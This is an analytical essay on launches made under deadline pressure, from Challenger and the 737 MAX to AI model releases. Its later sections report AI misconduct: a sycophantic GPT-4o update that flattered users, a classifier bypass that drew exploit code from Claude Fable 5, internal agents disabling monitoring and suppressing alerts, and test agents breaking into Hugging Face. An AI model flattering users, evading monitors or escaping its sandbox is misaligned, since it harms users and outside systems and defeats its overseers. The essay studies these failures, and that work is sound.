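The Rogers Commission reconstructed that evening from testimony. Thiokol's engineers in Utah presented their concerns by telephone to managers at Marshall and at the launch site in Florida. Boisjoly said he could not quantify the danger. Another participant pointed out that soot had also passed a seal on a flight at 75°F. Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, nevertheless recommended waiting until the rings were at 53°F or warmer, and Joe Kilminster, who managed Thiokol's booster programme, supported him.

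Larry Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, disputed the engineers' reasoning. He objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one. He also said the rule might ground the shuttle until April. His colleague George Hardy said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

Kilminster asked for five minutes to confer privately with his colleagues, and they took about thirty. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against launching. Jerry Mason, the senior manager present, said they needed a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided without polling the engineers. At about 11 p.m. Kilminster told NASA that the evidence was inconclusive and that Thiokol now recommended launching.

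Lund's testimony describes the reversed burden of proof most clearly. He said that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that its rockets were ready, but that evening he felt he had to show that they were not. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he told the commission.

Later that night Mulloy and his superior, Stanley Reinartz, phoned Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme. They discussed the rough seas facing the booster recovery ships, but not the O-rings. Aldrich, the launch director Gene Thomas, and Jesse Moore, the NASA official in charge of space flight, testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. Thomas said that if they had known, they would not have launched.

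Marshall's booster office therefore pressed for the launch, and the leaders above it did not learn that anyone had objected. This resembles how a government unit can steer a decision by controlling information, as described earlier. NASA headquarters was still partly responsible, because Thiokol and Marshall had briefed it on the damaged rings in August 1985, and the commission thought that briefing was detailed enough to require repairs before another flight.

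The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position to accommodate a major customer. Mason denied that the remarks from Marshall had much effect on him. The commercial motive could also have favoured caution, because Boisjoly had warned in 1985 that Thiokol might lose the contract to a competitor if it did not solve the seal problem.

### Did the managers follow the rules or gamble?

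By contrast, Diane Vaughan, who coined the term "normalisation of deviance", concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that managers had largely followed the safety rules. She had expected to find that they broke them to keep to the schedule. A waiver, for example, was an ordinary procedure for proceeding with a known problem after recording the reasons. Vaughan found that before successive launches, engineers repeatedly saw a sign of danger, analysed it and decided that the risk was acceptable, and the next flight then seemed to confirm their decision. Each step was small, and the people taking it compared it with the previous step rather than with the original design.

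She also argued that pressure to launch was so much a part of daily work that nobody had to choose launching over safety. On the final evening, Mulloy questioned the engineers' data as he would have at any review. NASA expected numbers, but the ones Thiokol's engineers had were incomplete and seemed contradictory.

The rival account is that managers knew the danger and gambled. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, sums up the commission's view that managers at Marshall and Thiokol "had known (or should have known)" that the joints were hazardous. But a manager who should have known about a danger but did not may have been negligent without gambling.

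Much of the record before mid-1985 supports Vaughan. Managers wrote down why they accepted the damage, and Boisjoly himself had been comfortable with further flights in warmer weather. Hardy also refused to overrule Thiokol, which is hard to explain if he was determined to launch whatever the risk.

Her account fits the last six months less well. NASA's rules required Marshall to report a formal bar on launching to the programme's managers in Houston, who apparently never heard of this one. In December 1985 Thiokol asked Marshall to list the O-ring problem as closed, although its engineers were still looking for a repair. Brian Russell, who drafted the request, said he did it "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy testified that he had rejected the request and other staff had entered the closure by mistake. Either way, the problem was removed from the list of open issues just before Challenger's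 launch.

Normalisation of deviance best explains how managers came to accept the damage, but it does not fully explain why they withheld the objection that night, and it does not excuse them. Escalation of commitment may have contributed. Mulloy joined the programme in 1982 and had not chosen the joint's design, but he had personally waived the launch constraint for earlier flights, and stopping the January launch would have cast doubt on those waivers. No testimony shows that he was protecting them.

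### Columbia

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam struck the wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch. The damage destroyed the shuttle on its return to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that foam had come loose on many earlier flights and that NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. NASA had also promised to launch a section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, which required ten shuttle flights in less than 16 months. Headquarters distributed a screen saver that counted down to the date. The board thought this deadline might have subtly influenced how managers handled both Columbia's foam strike and a similar one three months earlier. Engineers who wanted photographs of the wing in orbit had to prove that there was a danger, although they needed the photographs to find out. The board had stronger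 evidence that NASA had grown used to foam loss than that the deadline affected managers' decisions.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one faulty sensor on each plane indicated that the nose was too high. The final report of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), written by the Democratic majority's staff, examined how Boeing developed the aircraft.

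Boeing was competing with a new Airbus model and promised airlines that pilots of the older 737 would need no simulator training to fly the new 737 MAX. In 2011 it agreed to take $1 million off the price of each aircraft sold to Southwest Airlines if regulators required such training. Evidence that pilots needed the training could therefore cost Boeing money. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the flight-control software MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and he judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Boeing did not report the test to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, although several Boeing employees authorised to act on the FAA's behalf knew about it.

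In 2013 Boeing staff discussed the risk that calling MCAS a new function would lead to more certification work and training. The company later made the software much more powerful, and key FAA officials did not learn of the change. The FAA therefore completed its review without information it needed, so the launch was premature even though it had formal approval.

Most of the pressure came from the managers of the MAX programme, who kept a countdown clock in a meeting room. The committee had much more evidence about them than about what Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, knew before the first crash. The FAA's leaders had a clear warning soon after that crash, in December 2018, when the agency's own analysis predicted about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if Boeing did not correct the software. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a correction,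 and the second crash followed about three months later.

The Boeing 737 MAX case mainly shows how strongly an early commitment can constrain later decisions. It resembles escalation of commitment, but Boeing's managers had a financial motive as well as pride, since simulator training would have cost the company money on every aircraft it had promised to Southwest. Normalisation of deviance explains less, because the MAX had been in service for only 17 months before the first crash.

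### Uber's test car

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (2019) found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision. The software never identified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing the road outside marked crossings. It predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact but then waited a second before acting, a delay Uber had added to prevent braking for false alarms.

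Uber relied on a human operator to take over, but she was looking down at her phone. Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one a few months earlier, and had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving. The board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture, noting that the group running the tests had no safety division or formal safety plan.

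The pressure seems to have come from that group, which had to prove its worth to a new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi. *Uber's Self-Driving Cars Were Struggling Before Arizona Crash* (The New York Times, 2018) reported that the group was preparing to give him a demonstration ride in April. Its cars were struggling to meet a target of 13 miles between human interventions. Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in the group, emailed its leaders to warn that cars were being damaged nearly every other day, according to *The Uber Whistleblower's Email* (The Information, 2018). Neither article shows that Khosrowshahi saw the warning.

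Uber practised concurrency on a public road, exposing other people to the system's faults while still developing it. Miller's email also suggests that minor collisions had become routine. The safety board counted 37 earlier crashes involving Uber's test cars in automated mode, but another vehicle had struck the Uber car in 33 of them, so staff had some reason not to blame the software. The case does not meet the strict definition of premature deployment, because neither Uber nor Arizona required a review that the company could have skipped.

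### The launches nobody investigates

Official inquiries usually begin with a disaster, so they provide little evidence about launches that went ahead under equal pressure and did no harm. NASA's managers made a similar mistake on the night before Challenger's launch. They looked only at flights with damaged seals and saw no link to temperature, because the damage had occurred in both warm and cold weather.

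The Rogers Commission also included the flights without seal damage. Three of the 20 launches at 66°F or above had damaged the seals between booster segments, as had all four launches at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven with damage would have been about 1 in 300. The managers had these records but left most of them out of their comparison.

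Someone who studies only Challenger, Columbia, the 737 MAX and Uber's self-driving car will find deadlines and overruled warnings in each. If most large engineering projects have tight deadlines and at least one worried engineer, finding both after an accident is weak evidence of what caused it. Hindsight adds to the problem, because investigators search the files for the warning that proved correct and have less reason to collect the ones that proved wrong.

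The inquiries are more reliable on questions that do not depend on comparison, such as who knew about a test result and whether they passed it on. They can also contain evidence that managers were not simply acting in haste. NASA postponed Challenger's launch because of crosswinds the day before the accident, so its managers would accept a delay when a written limit required it. They had no such limit for seal temperature, and Thiokol's engineers had to argue for one overnight.

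To measure how much commitments matter, researchers would need to select launches based on what happened beforehand. They could take every shuttle flight, or every new aircraft, for which an engineer had formally recommended waiting, and record whether managers waited and how the launch turned out. The sample would include the six flights that Mulloy allowed after the launch constraint of July 1985, all of which returned safely.

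## What happened when AI models were released after short or incomplete review?

No official inquiry as thorough as the Rogers Commission has reconstructed an AI company's decision to release a model. The record consists of companies' own accounts, testimony from one lawsuit, and news reports that often rely on unnamed staff. Like the accident inquiries, these cases can't show how often companies cut a review short, but they give some evidence of who set the release date, what the reviewers said and who made the final decision.

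### Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India

In 2021 OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models. Microsoft (2023) told the British government that if a model had reached capability thresholds agreed by the two companies, the board had to review it before its first release or its use in another product. Microsoft also said the board had reviewed GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

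Before that release, in 2022, Microsoft had already tested GPT-4 on some users of its search engine, Bing, in India without the board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, described the test to The New York Times in 2024. The Indian news site Madhyamam, summarising a 2026 investigation by The New Yorker, reports that Microsoft ran the test against OpenAI's advice. Tasha McCauley, a member of OpenAI's board of directors, heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which Sam Altman had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, said the incident was "kind of completely ignored."

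Madhyamam also says that nobody told OpenAI's leaders at the time. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's advice against the test, unless more junior staff gave the advice. It is more certain that the Indian tests involved GPT-4. Microsoft first told The New York Times that they had not, but later confirmed that they had, and a company has little reason to admit this falsely.

Microsoft could have learned from user complaints in India before it launched the new Bing to a limited group in February 2023. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reports that people were complaining about a Bing chatbot called Sydney in November 2022. Soon after the February launch, the chatbot told the journalist Kevin Roose that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it loved him (Fortune, 2023). Microsoft then limited conversations to five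 turns. A spokesperson told Semafor that the company had been testing chat features in India since late 2020, using earlier models, and that the results had informed the new Bing. Because Microsoft tried several versions there, it is unclear from these reports whether the people who complained had been talking to GPT-4.

OpenAI had also warned Microsoft against putting GPT-4 into Bing too early, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *OpenAI warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* (Dixit, 2023). The pressure for an early launch therefore came from Microsoft, not OpenAI. The team that built Bing had an obvious interest in launching early, but no published evidence shows who at Microsoft approved the Indian test or whether that team asked for it.

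In 2024 Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI, sued the company, alleging that it had betrayed its non-profit mission. The case went to trial in 2026. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified under oath by video that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). When asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no." Musk's lawyer Steven Molo made an apparently related claim that Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one, according to the Piedmont Exedra.

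Murati was in a position to know what Altman had told her, and lying under oath would have been a crime. Her account of the conversation, if accurate, means that the chief executive was trying to avoid the review, but it does not prove that the model skipped it. Musk's lawyers had a reason to stress her testimony, since attacking Altman's credibility was part of their case, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). OpenAI called the lawsuit an attempt to undermine a competitor of Musk's own AI company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

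### Google's Bard

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within weeks Google's management declared a "code red", and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, moved teams onto AI products. The New York Times reported in January 2023 that Google planned a "green lane" to speed up reviews of whether its AI products were fair and ethical. Pichai announced a chatbot called Bard on 6 February, the day before Microsoft presented the new Bing. Google opened Bard to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March.

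Google's Responsible Innovation group was meant to assess Bard before its launch. In April 2023 The New York Times reported that two of the group's reviewers had tried to stop the launch because they believed Bard made inaccurate and dangerous statements. Bloomberg, which spoke to 18 current and former employees, found similar objections among other staff. One had written that Bard's advice on landing a plane would lead to a crash, and another that its answers about scuba diving could cause serious injury or death.

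Both outlets said Jen Gennai, the head of the review group, had overruled her reviewers. According to The New York Times, she removed their recommendation from the report and played down the risks. Gennai replied that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks to the list. She also said that reviewers were not supposed to decide whether to proceed, because Bard was an experiment. By her account, senior leaders from product, research and business then approved a limited launch with more safeguards and a disclaimer.

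The two sides disagree about what Gennai changed, and this could be settled only by comparing the two versions of the report. They agree that Google launched the product despite opposition from some reviewers. The launch was premature if Google's rules gave reviewers a say in it. If Gennai is right that experiments were exempt, Google could remove that say by calling a product an experiment, even if the product was open to the public in two countries.

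Of these cases, Bard comes closest to fitting the explanation based on units, because product leaders helped make the decision. But Pichai had already made speed a priority, and neither report describes product leaders persuading a reluctant superior. The head of the reviewers' own group, who had to answer to senior executives, was also the first to set aside their recommendation.

### GPT-4o and its week of tests

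In July 2023 OpenAI promised the White House that it would test new models for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The company released GPT-4o, which handles speech and images as well as text, on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference.

The Washington Post investigated the launch in an article that the Sun Journal republished that July. Three people familiar with the matter, who spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation, said that some safety staff felt pressure to rush through a new testing protocol. OpenAI's leaders had set the May launch date. The company invited employees to a launch party before testing had begun.

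Staff squeezed the tests into a single week. A member of the testing team told the Post that a week had been enough to finish, but that it was not the best way to work and the company was rethinking its approach. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

Whether the week was long enough depends on a result that is still disputed. In September 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that a later analysis had found GPT-4o too persuasive for OpenAI's internal standards. OpenAI's August report on the model had rated the risk from persuasion as medium, the highest level its rules then allowed for release. If the Journal's sources are right, more time would have changed the decision, but the staff may instead have reached the correct rating despite bad conditions.

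The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025, sued OpenAI, alleging that Altman personally refused to give safety staff more time before the GPT-4o launch. OpenAI denies responsibility for Raine's death. An allegation in a complaint is weaker evidence than testimony, but this one is consistent with the Post's sources, who said the company's top leadership set the launch date.

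### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented dispute concerns an update to GPT-4o, by then the standard model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened and why the company's review did not prevent it.

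OpenAI adjusts its models partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, staff added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so the new signal rewarded agreement. This and other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

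The update then went through several kinds of review:

- Staff ran it on stored sets of questions that measured its skill at mathematics, coding and conversation, its personality and its general usefulness.
- Experienced model designers talked to it at length in what the company called "vibe checks".
- Safety tests, which could block a launch, looked mainly for ways a malicious user could do harm. Staff also tested the model's answers in high-stakes situations, such as questions about suicide or health.
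- A small number of users received the new version in an A/B test, which compares two versions by how people respond to each.

None of these tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but the company had not made that work part of its release process.

The stored tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based on these impressions alone. It launched the update because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

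The A/B test had two weaknesses that more users would not have fixed. It measured whether users liked the answers, whereas the testers were worried about whether the answers were good for users. It also combined all the answers into one overall result, on which rare dangerous answers could have little effect. In an invented example, users approve of 70% of the old version's answers and 73% of the new version's ordinary answers, but one in 100 of the new version's answers encourages somebody to do something dangerous. If users disliked every dangerous answer, the new version would still win, with approval of about 72.3%. If they liked 90% of the dangerous answers, approval would rise to about 73.2%, and those answers would count in the new version's favour.

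The A/B test was also not independent of the training, because OpenAI had trained the model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and the test's measures included the same kind of rating. A model trained to earn approval will probably do well on a measure of approval, whether or not it has improved in other ways. Only the expert testers judged the model without relying on users' ratings or a fixed list of questions. Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust the automated tests and A/B results over the expert testers' judgement.

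Once OpenAI treated approval as the measure of success, the testers could not win the argument. Like Thiokol's engineers on the night before Challenger's launch, they had a real concern but could not quantify it. OpenAI describes the choice as launching or withholding the update. It does not mention a middle course, such as waiting a week while staff worked out what the testers had noticed and wrote a test for it.

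Expert testers' objections, however, can reflect personal taste, and a company that stopped every update because a tester disliked its tone would rarely improve its models. If testers had felt uneasy about several earlier updates that turned out well, OpenAI had some reason to discount their unease this time. The company has not published how often earlier unease proved unfounded.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the model was clearly misbehaving. Staff changed its standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. This quick reversal supports OpenAI's view that use reveals faults that tests miss, but it could not undo the effects of any advice people had already followed.

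The company promised to treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B test results are good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before general release. These changes would allow a tester's impression to stop a launch, but someone would still have to decide how strong that impression must be.

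The update was a borderline case of premature deployment under the strict definition. Staff completed the review the company required, and under its rules a vague concern about behaviour was not a reason to stop the release.

OpenAI's account mentions no deadline and does not identify who made the decision. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that the team responsible for the model's behaviour had found the new version too eager to validate users, and that people in the A/B test were more likely to come back to that version each day. The company therefore had a commercial reason to prefer the A/B test result to the team's finding. Neither account describes a product team arguing for the launch.

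### Shorter tests and late reports

Around the time of that update, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time for safety testing. Eight people familiar with the tests said that staff and outside groups now had days to assess the company's latest models, compared with months previously. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one of them said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. Some testers had less than a week with o3, released on 16 April 2025. The sources blamed competition for the change.

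Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that automation had made its tests more efficient. Automation could reasonably explain part of the reduction, because a computer can repeat a known test much faster than a person can. It helps less with faults that nobody has thought to test for, such as the ones testers found two months into their work on GPT-4. A shorter review can therefore be complete by the company's rules and still find fewer faults.

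Other companies released models before publishing system cards, which are developers' reports on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and published a first, short model card about three weeks later. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that Google had already tested the model's safety. Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July and published a card for it on 20 August. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said soon after the launch that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but xAI had not yet released the results.

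If Doshi and Hendrycks are right, both companies had done at least some of their testing before launch and published the reports later. During the weeks in between, outsiders could not tell whether a company had finished its tests or was still running them. Google had promised in 2023 to publish reports on all its significant new models, but it had not committed to publishing them by launch day. Google also called Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental", which allowed it to apply a lighter standard to a model that the public could use, as it had with Bard.

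### Why Claude Fable 5 was suspended

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, withdrew it three days later because of a government order, and restored it on 1 July. At first sight, the interruption of about 18 days looks like the clearest sign of a failed review.

Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which is so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted organisations. Anthropic added classifiers to Fable 5. These smaller AI systems detect dangerous requests and pass them to an older, weaker model. The safety of releasing Fable 5 to the public therefore depended largely on whether people could get around the classifiers.

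Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes thousands of hours of pre-launch testing in which its own staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers tried to defeat the model's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, a single method that would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic concluded that the safeguards were "robust enough for a general release", according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

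Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower bypass, prompting Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Reddie (2026) reports in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the government. On 12 June the Department of Commerce barred all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

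Anthropic objected that the discovery did not justify recalling a product. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If so, the bypass gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic had set the classifiers to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and it argued that the Amazon method only got requests within that margin through.

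A senior official gave a different reason for the government's distrust, blaming Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with the vulnerabilities, according to Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. That complaint is more about how the company reacted to the finding than about whether it had skipped a test. The two sides were already on bad terms. In March the Pentagon had named Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a quarrel over military uses of its models, according to The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable*.

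The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new classifier that Anthropic said blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often than before. Anthropic said that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong.

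The dispute was therefore about whether the review had been good enough, and nobody has shown that Anthropic left it unfinished. The company says it warned at launch that people would find some jailbreaks, so finding a narrow one did not contradict its published judgement. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* makes the stronger case for the government, which is that Anthropic itself thought the model too dangerous to release without safeguards, so an easy way around them would have created a serious and foreseeable risk. On the public evidence, the Amazon method was too narrow to create such a risk. But this conclusion depends heavily on Anthropic's own comparison with other models, and the government's letter gave no details of its concern.

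A week before the launch, President Trump had signed an executive order asking companies to give the government access to new models 30 days before general release. Anthropic therefore could not have given 30 days' notice under the order, although government testers had already been working on the safeguards for some weeks. The order did not require the company to wait for approval.

In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on the safeguards by moving staff from other teams. This may mean that the safeguards were not ready as the launch date approached, or that the company was taking unusual care. Anthropic does not say in either statement who chose the date. It was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, which gave the whole company a reason to want a successful launch.

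After the suspension, Anthropic promised the US government expanded access to important models before release. But that September it declined to let Britain's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before launch. Ticong (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that the decision caused concern at the institute and elsewhere in the British government. The refusal broke no binding rule, because the institute has no legal power to demand a test. The case shows that a developer can still choose which outsiders review its models.

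### Who pressed for release?

| Release | State of the review | Who set the date or decided | Best evidence | Is a unit shown to have pressed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in Bing, India (2022) | Joint board had not approved | Microsoft, person unknown | Company admission and press reports | No, only the company |
| Bard (2023) | Some reviewers opposed the launch | Senior leaders, after Pichai ordered haste | Unnamed staff and a named manager's reply | No, though product leaders helped decide |
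| GPT-4 Turbo (2023) | Allegedly skipped | Altman, allegedly | Sworn testimony and a lawyer's claim | No |
| GPT-4o (2024) | Finished in about a week | OpenAI's leaders | Unnamed staff and company reply | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Finished, according to Google; report late | Unknown | Company statements | No |
| o3 (2025) | Less than a week for some testers | Unknown | Unnamed staff and company reply | No |
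| GPT-4o update (2025) | Finished; testers' doubts outweighed | OpenAI, person unknown | Company's own account | No |
| Grok 4 (2025) | Tests done, according to an adviser; report late | Unknown | Adviser's statement | No |
| Claude Fable 5 (2026) | Finished, according to Anthropic; adequacy disputed | Anthropic, person unknown | Company's own account | No |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) | British institute had no access | Anthropic, person unknown | Unnamed officials | No |

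Only the Indian test clearly meets the definition of premature deployment. Bard meets it if Google's rules gave the reviewers a say, and GPT-4 Turbo meets it if Musk's lawyer is right. The other seven cases involve short tests, late reports, a disputed judgement or a refusal to admit an outside tester.

There is no public evidence in any of the ten cases that a unit below the company's top leadership pressed for release. Where anyone has identified who inside a company was rushing the release, it was the chief executive or a group of senior leaders.

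The lack of evidence that product teams influenced these releases may partly reflect the sources. Reviewers are the people most likely to complain to a journalist. They know that their objection failed, but they may not have attended the meeting where a product manager argued for the release date. Companies usually write "we decided", which hides any disagreement among their teams. For most of these releases, the lack of evidence is therefore a weak reason to think that product teams stayed out of the decision. It is a somewhat better reason for GPT-4o in 2024, because the people who complained about the rushed tests could have blamed product staff but instead blamed a date set by OpenAI's leaders.

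## Does deadline pressure also weaken testing and internal use?

An AI model can do harm before its public release, because companies test models as agents that write and run code, and their employees use such agents for real work. A deadline that weakens supervision of this testing and internal use can therefore cause harm even if the company completes every review it requires before release.

### Harm before the release gate

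If a chatbot gives dangerous advice during a test, only the tester reads it. An agent can send messages, copy files and log in to other computers, so its errors can affect people who have no connection with the company. Developers try to prevent this by isolating the agent to limit what it can reach, and by monitoring it so that staff can notice misbehaviour and stop it. A review held just before public release is too late to prevent harm during the preceding weeks of testing and internal use.

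A model under test may also be more dangerous than the version the public receives. To find out whether a model could carry out a cyberattack, staff have to remove the safeguards that would make it refuse. Otherwise the test would measure the safeguards rather than the model's capabilities. During such a test, isolation and monitoring provide almost all the protection for outsiders.

Longer testing reduces this danger only if staff use some of the time to improve the test environment or their monitoring. Suppose that agents in a poorly isolated test have a 1% chance each week of reaching an outside system. The chance of at least one incident is about 7.7% over eight weeks. If reviewers ask for 16 weeks of testing instead, it rises to about 15%. But if staff first improve the isolation and cut the weekly chance to 0.1%, the chance over 16 weeks is about 1.6%.

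Charlotte Stix and colleagues argued in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that companies will use their most advanced systems internally first, and that this use appeared to be ungoverned. They were particularly worried about companies using models with unintended goals to do AI research, which could lead to a loss of control. They also feared that a company could gain great power from its models without outsiders noticing.

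Stix and colleagues also reviewed how far existing legal frameworks apply to internal use, which depends partly on how each law defines its terms. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed later in 2025, defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, so giving a model to staff does not count as deployment, as it would in ordinary English. The Act deals with internal use separately, by requiring large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from it and to send the state summaries of their assessments. The European Union's AI Act treats supplying a system for a company's own use as putting it into service, but it exempts most research and testing before that point, so a dangerous test could fall outside the law even though internal deployment is covered.

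Some evidence already suggests that internal use can escape supervision. According to the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in early October 2026 that agents it had deployed internally were able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. A company that relies on monitoring to justify internal use has to show that the monitoring works on the models its staff are using.

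### Two employees' warnings

The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) gives the most detailed account of deadline pressure on testing. Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives that they were worried the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives told them the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so OpenAI could release the models on time. According to the employees, the company added no security protocols in response.

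This account rests partly on documents and partly on unnamed staff. Reporters saw messages in which employees raised the concern about monitoring and asked about weaknesses in the software OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety. It is unclear from the article whether the reporters also read the executives' answer or heard about it from the employees. Staff who were not authorised to speak publicly claimed that OpenAI added no protections, and that for months it dismissed similar concerns or acted on them too slowly.

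OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told The New York Times that the company took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He said OpenAI had slowed some AI development, and acknowledged "a need to move faster" in improving its security. His quoted remarks neither disputed nor confirmed the exchange with the executives. The article states that the newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright. The lawsuit is a reason to want the full messages published, but a weak reason to doubt that the reporters saw them.

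In this case executives pressed staff to hurry, whereas under the explanation based on units we would expect staff to press their leaders. A product team might have obtained the release date earlier and left the executives to defend it, but the article contains no evidence about who chose the date. It also doesn't name the executives who answered the emails. Employees said that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the daily decisions about security, and that Sam Altman was not closely involved, but this doesn't establish who replied.

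The executives may have had a sensible reason to want the tests to continue, since a safety review needs the results. But the employees were reportedly concerned about how closely the company monitored its models during tests, and a company can often improve monitoring without cancelling a test. It would help to know how many days the extra monitoring would have taken and whether anyone gave the executives an estimate.

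Deadlines may be only part of the explanation, because outside researchers described similar treatment when no launch was at stake. In July 2026 the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into OpenAI's systems. Stuckey wrote in a shared channel that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths, though he later apologised and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September the non-profit Objective-See Foundation reported a flaw that could expose a user's private chats. Patrick Wardle of the foundation said the report languished until he contacted Stuckey and friends at OpenAI directly.

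A security team has its own reason to dislike such reports, because they expose failures in its work. Rapid growth may also have left OpenAI without enough people or established procedures to handle them. Joshua Saxe, the chief technology officer of another security firm, said OpenAI's security was what he would expect from a research lab that had grown extremely fast and focused on beating competitors. If OpenAI neglected security generally, a later release date alone might not have made it monitor its tests better.

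### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models, one of them unreleased, in a supposedly isolated environment, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Agents running on the models reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* summarises allegations that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July.

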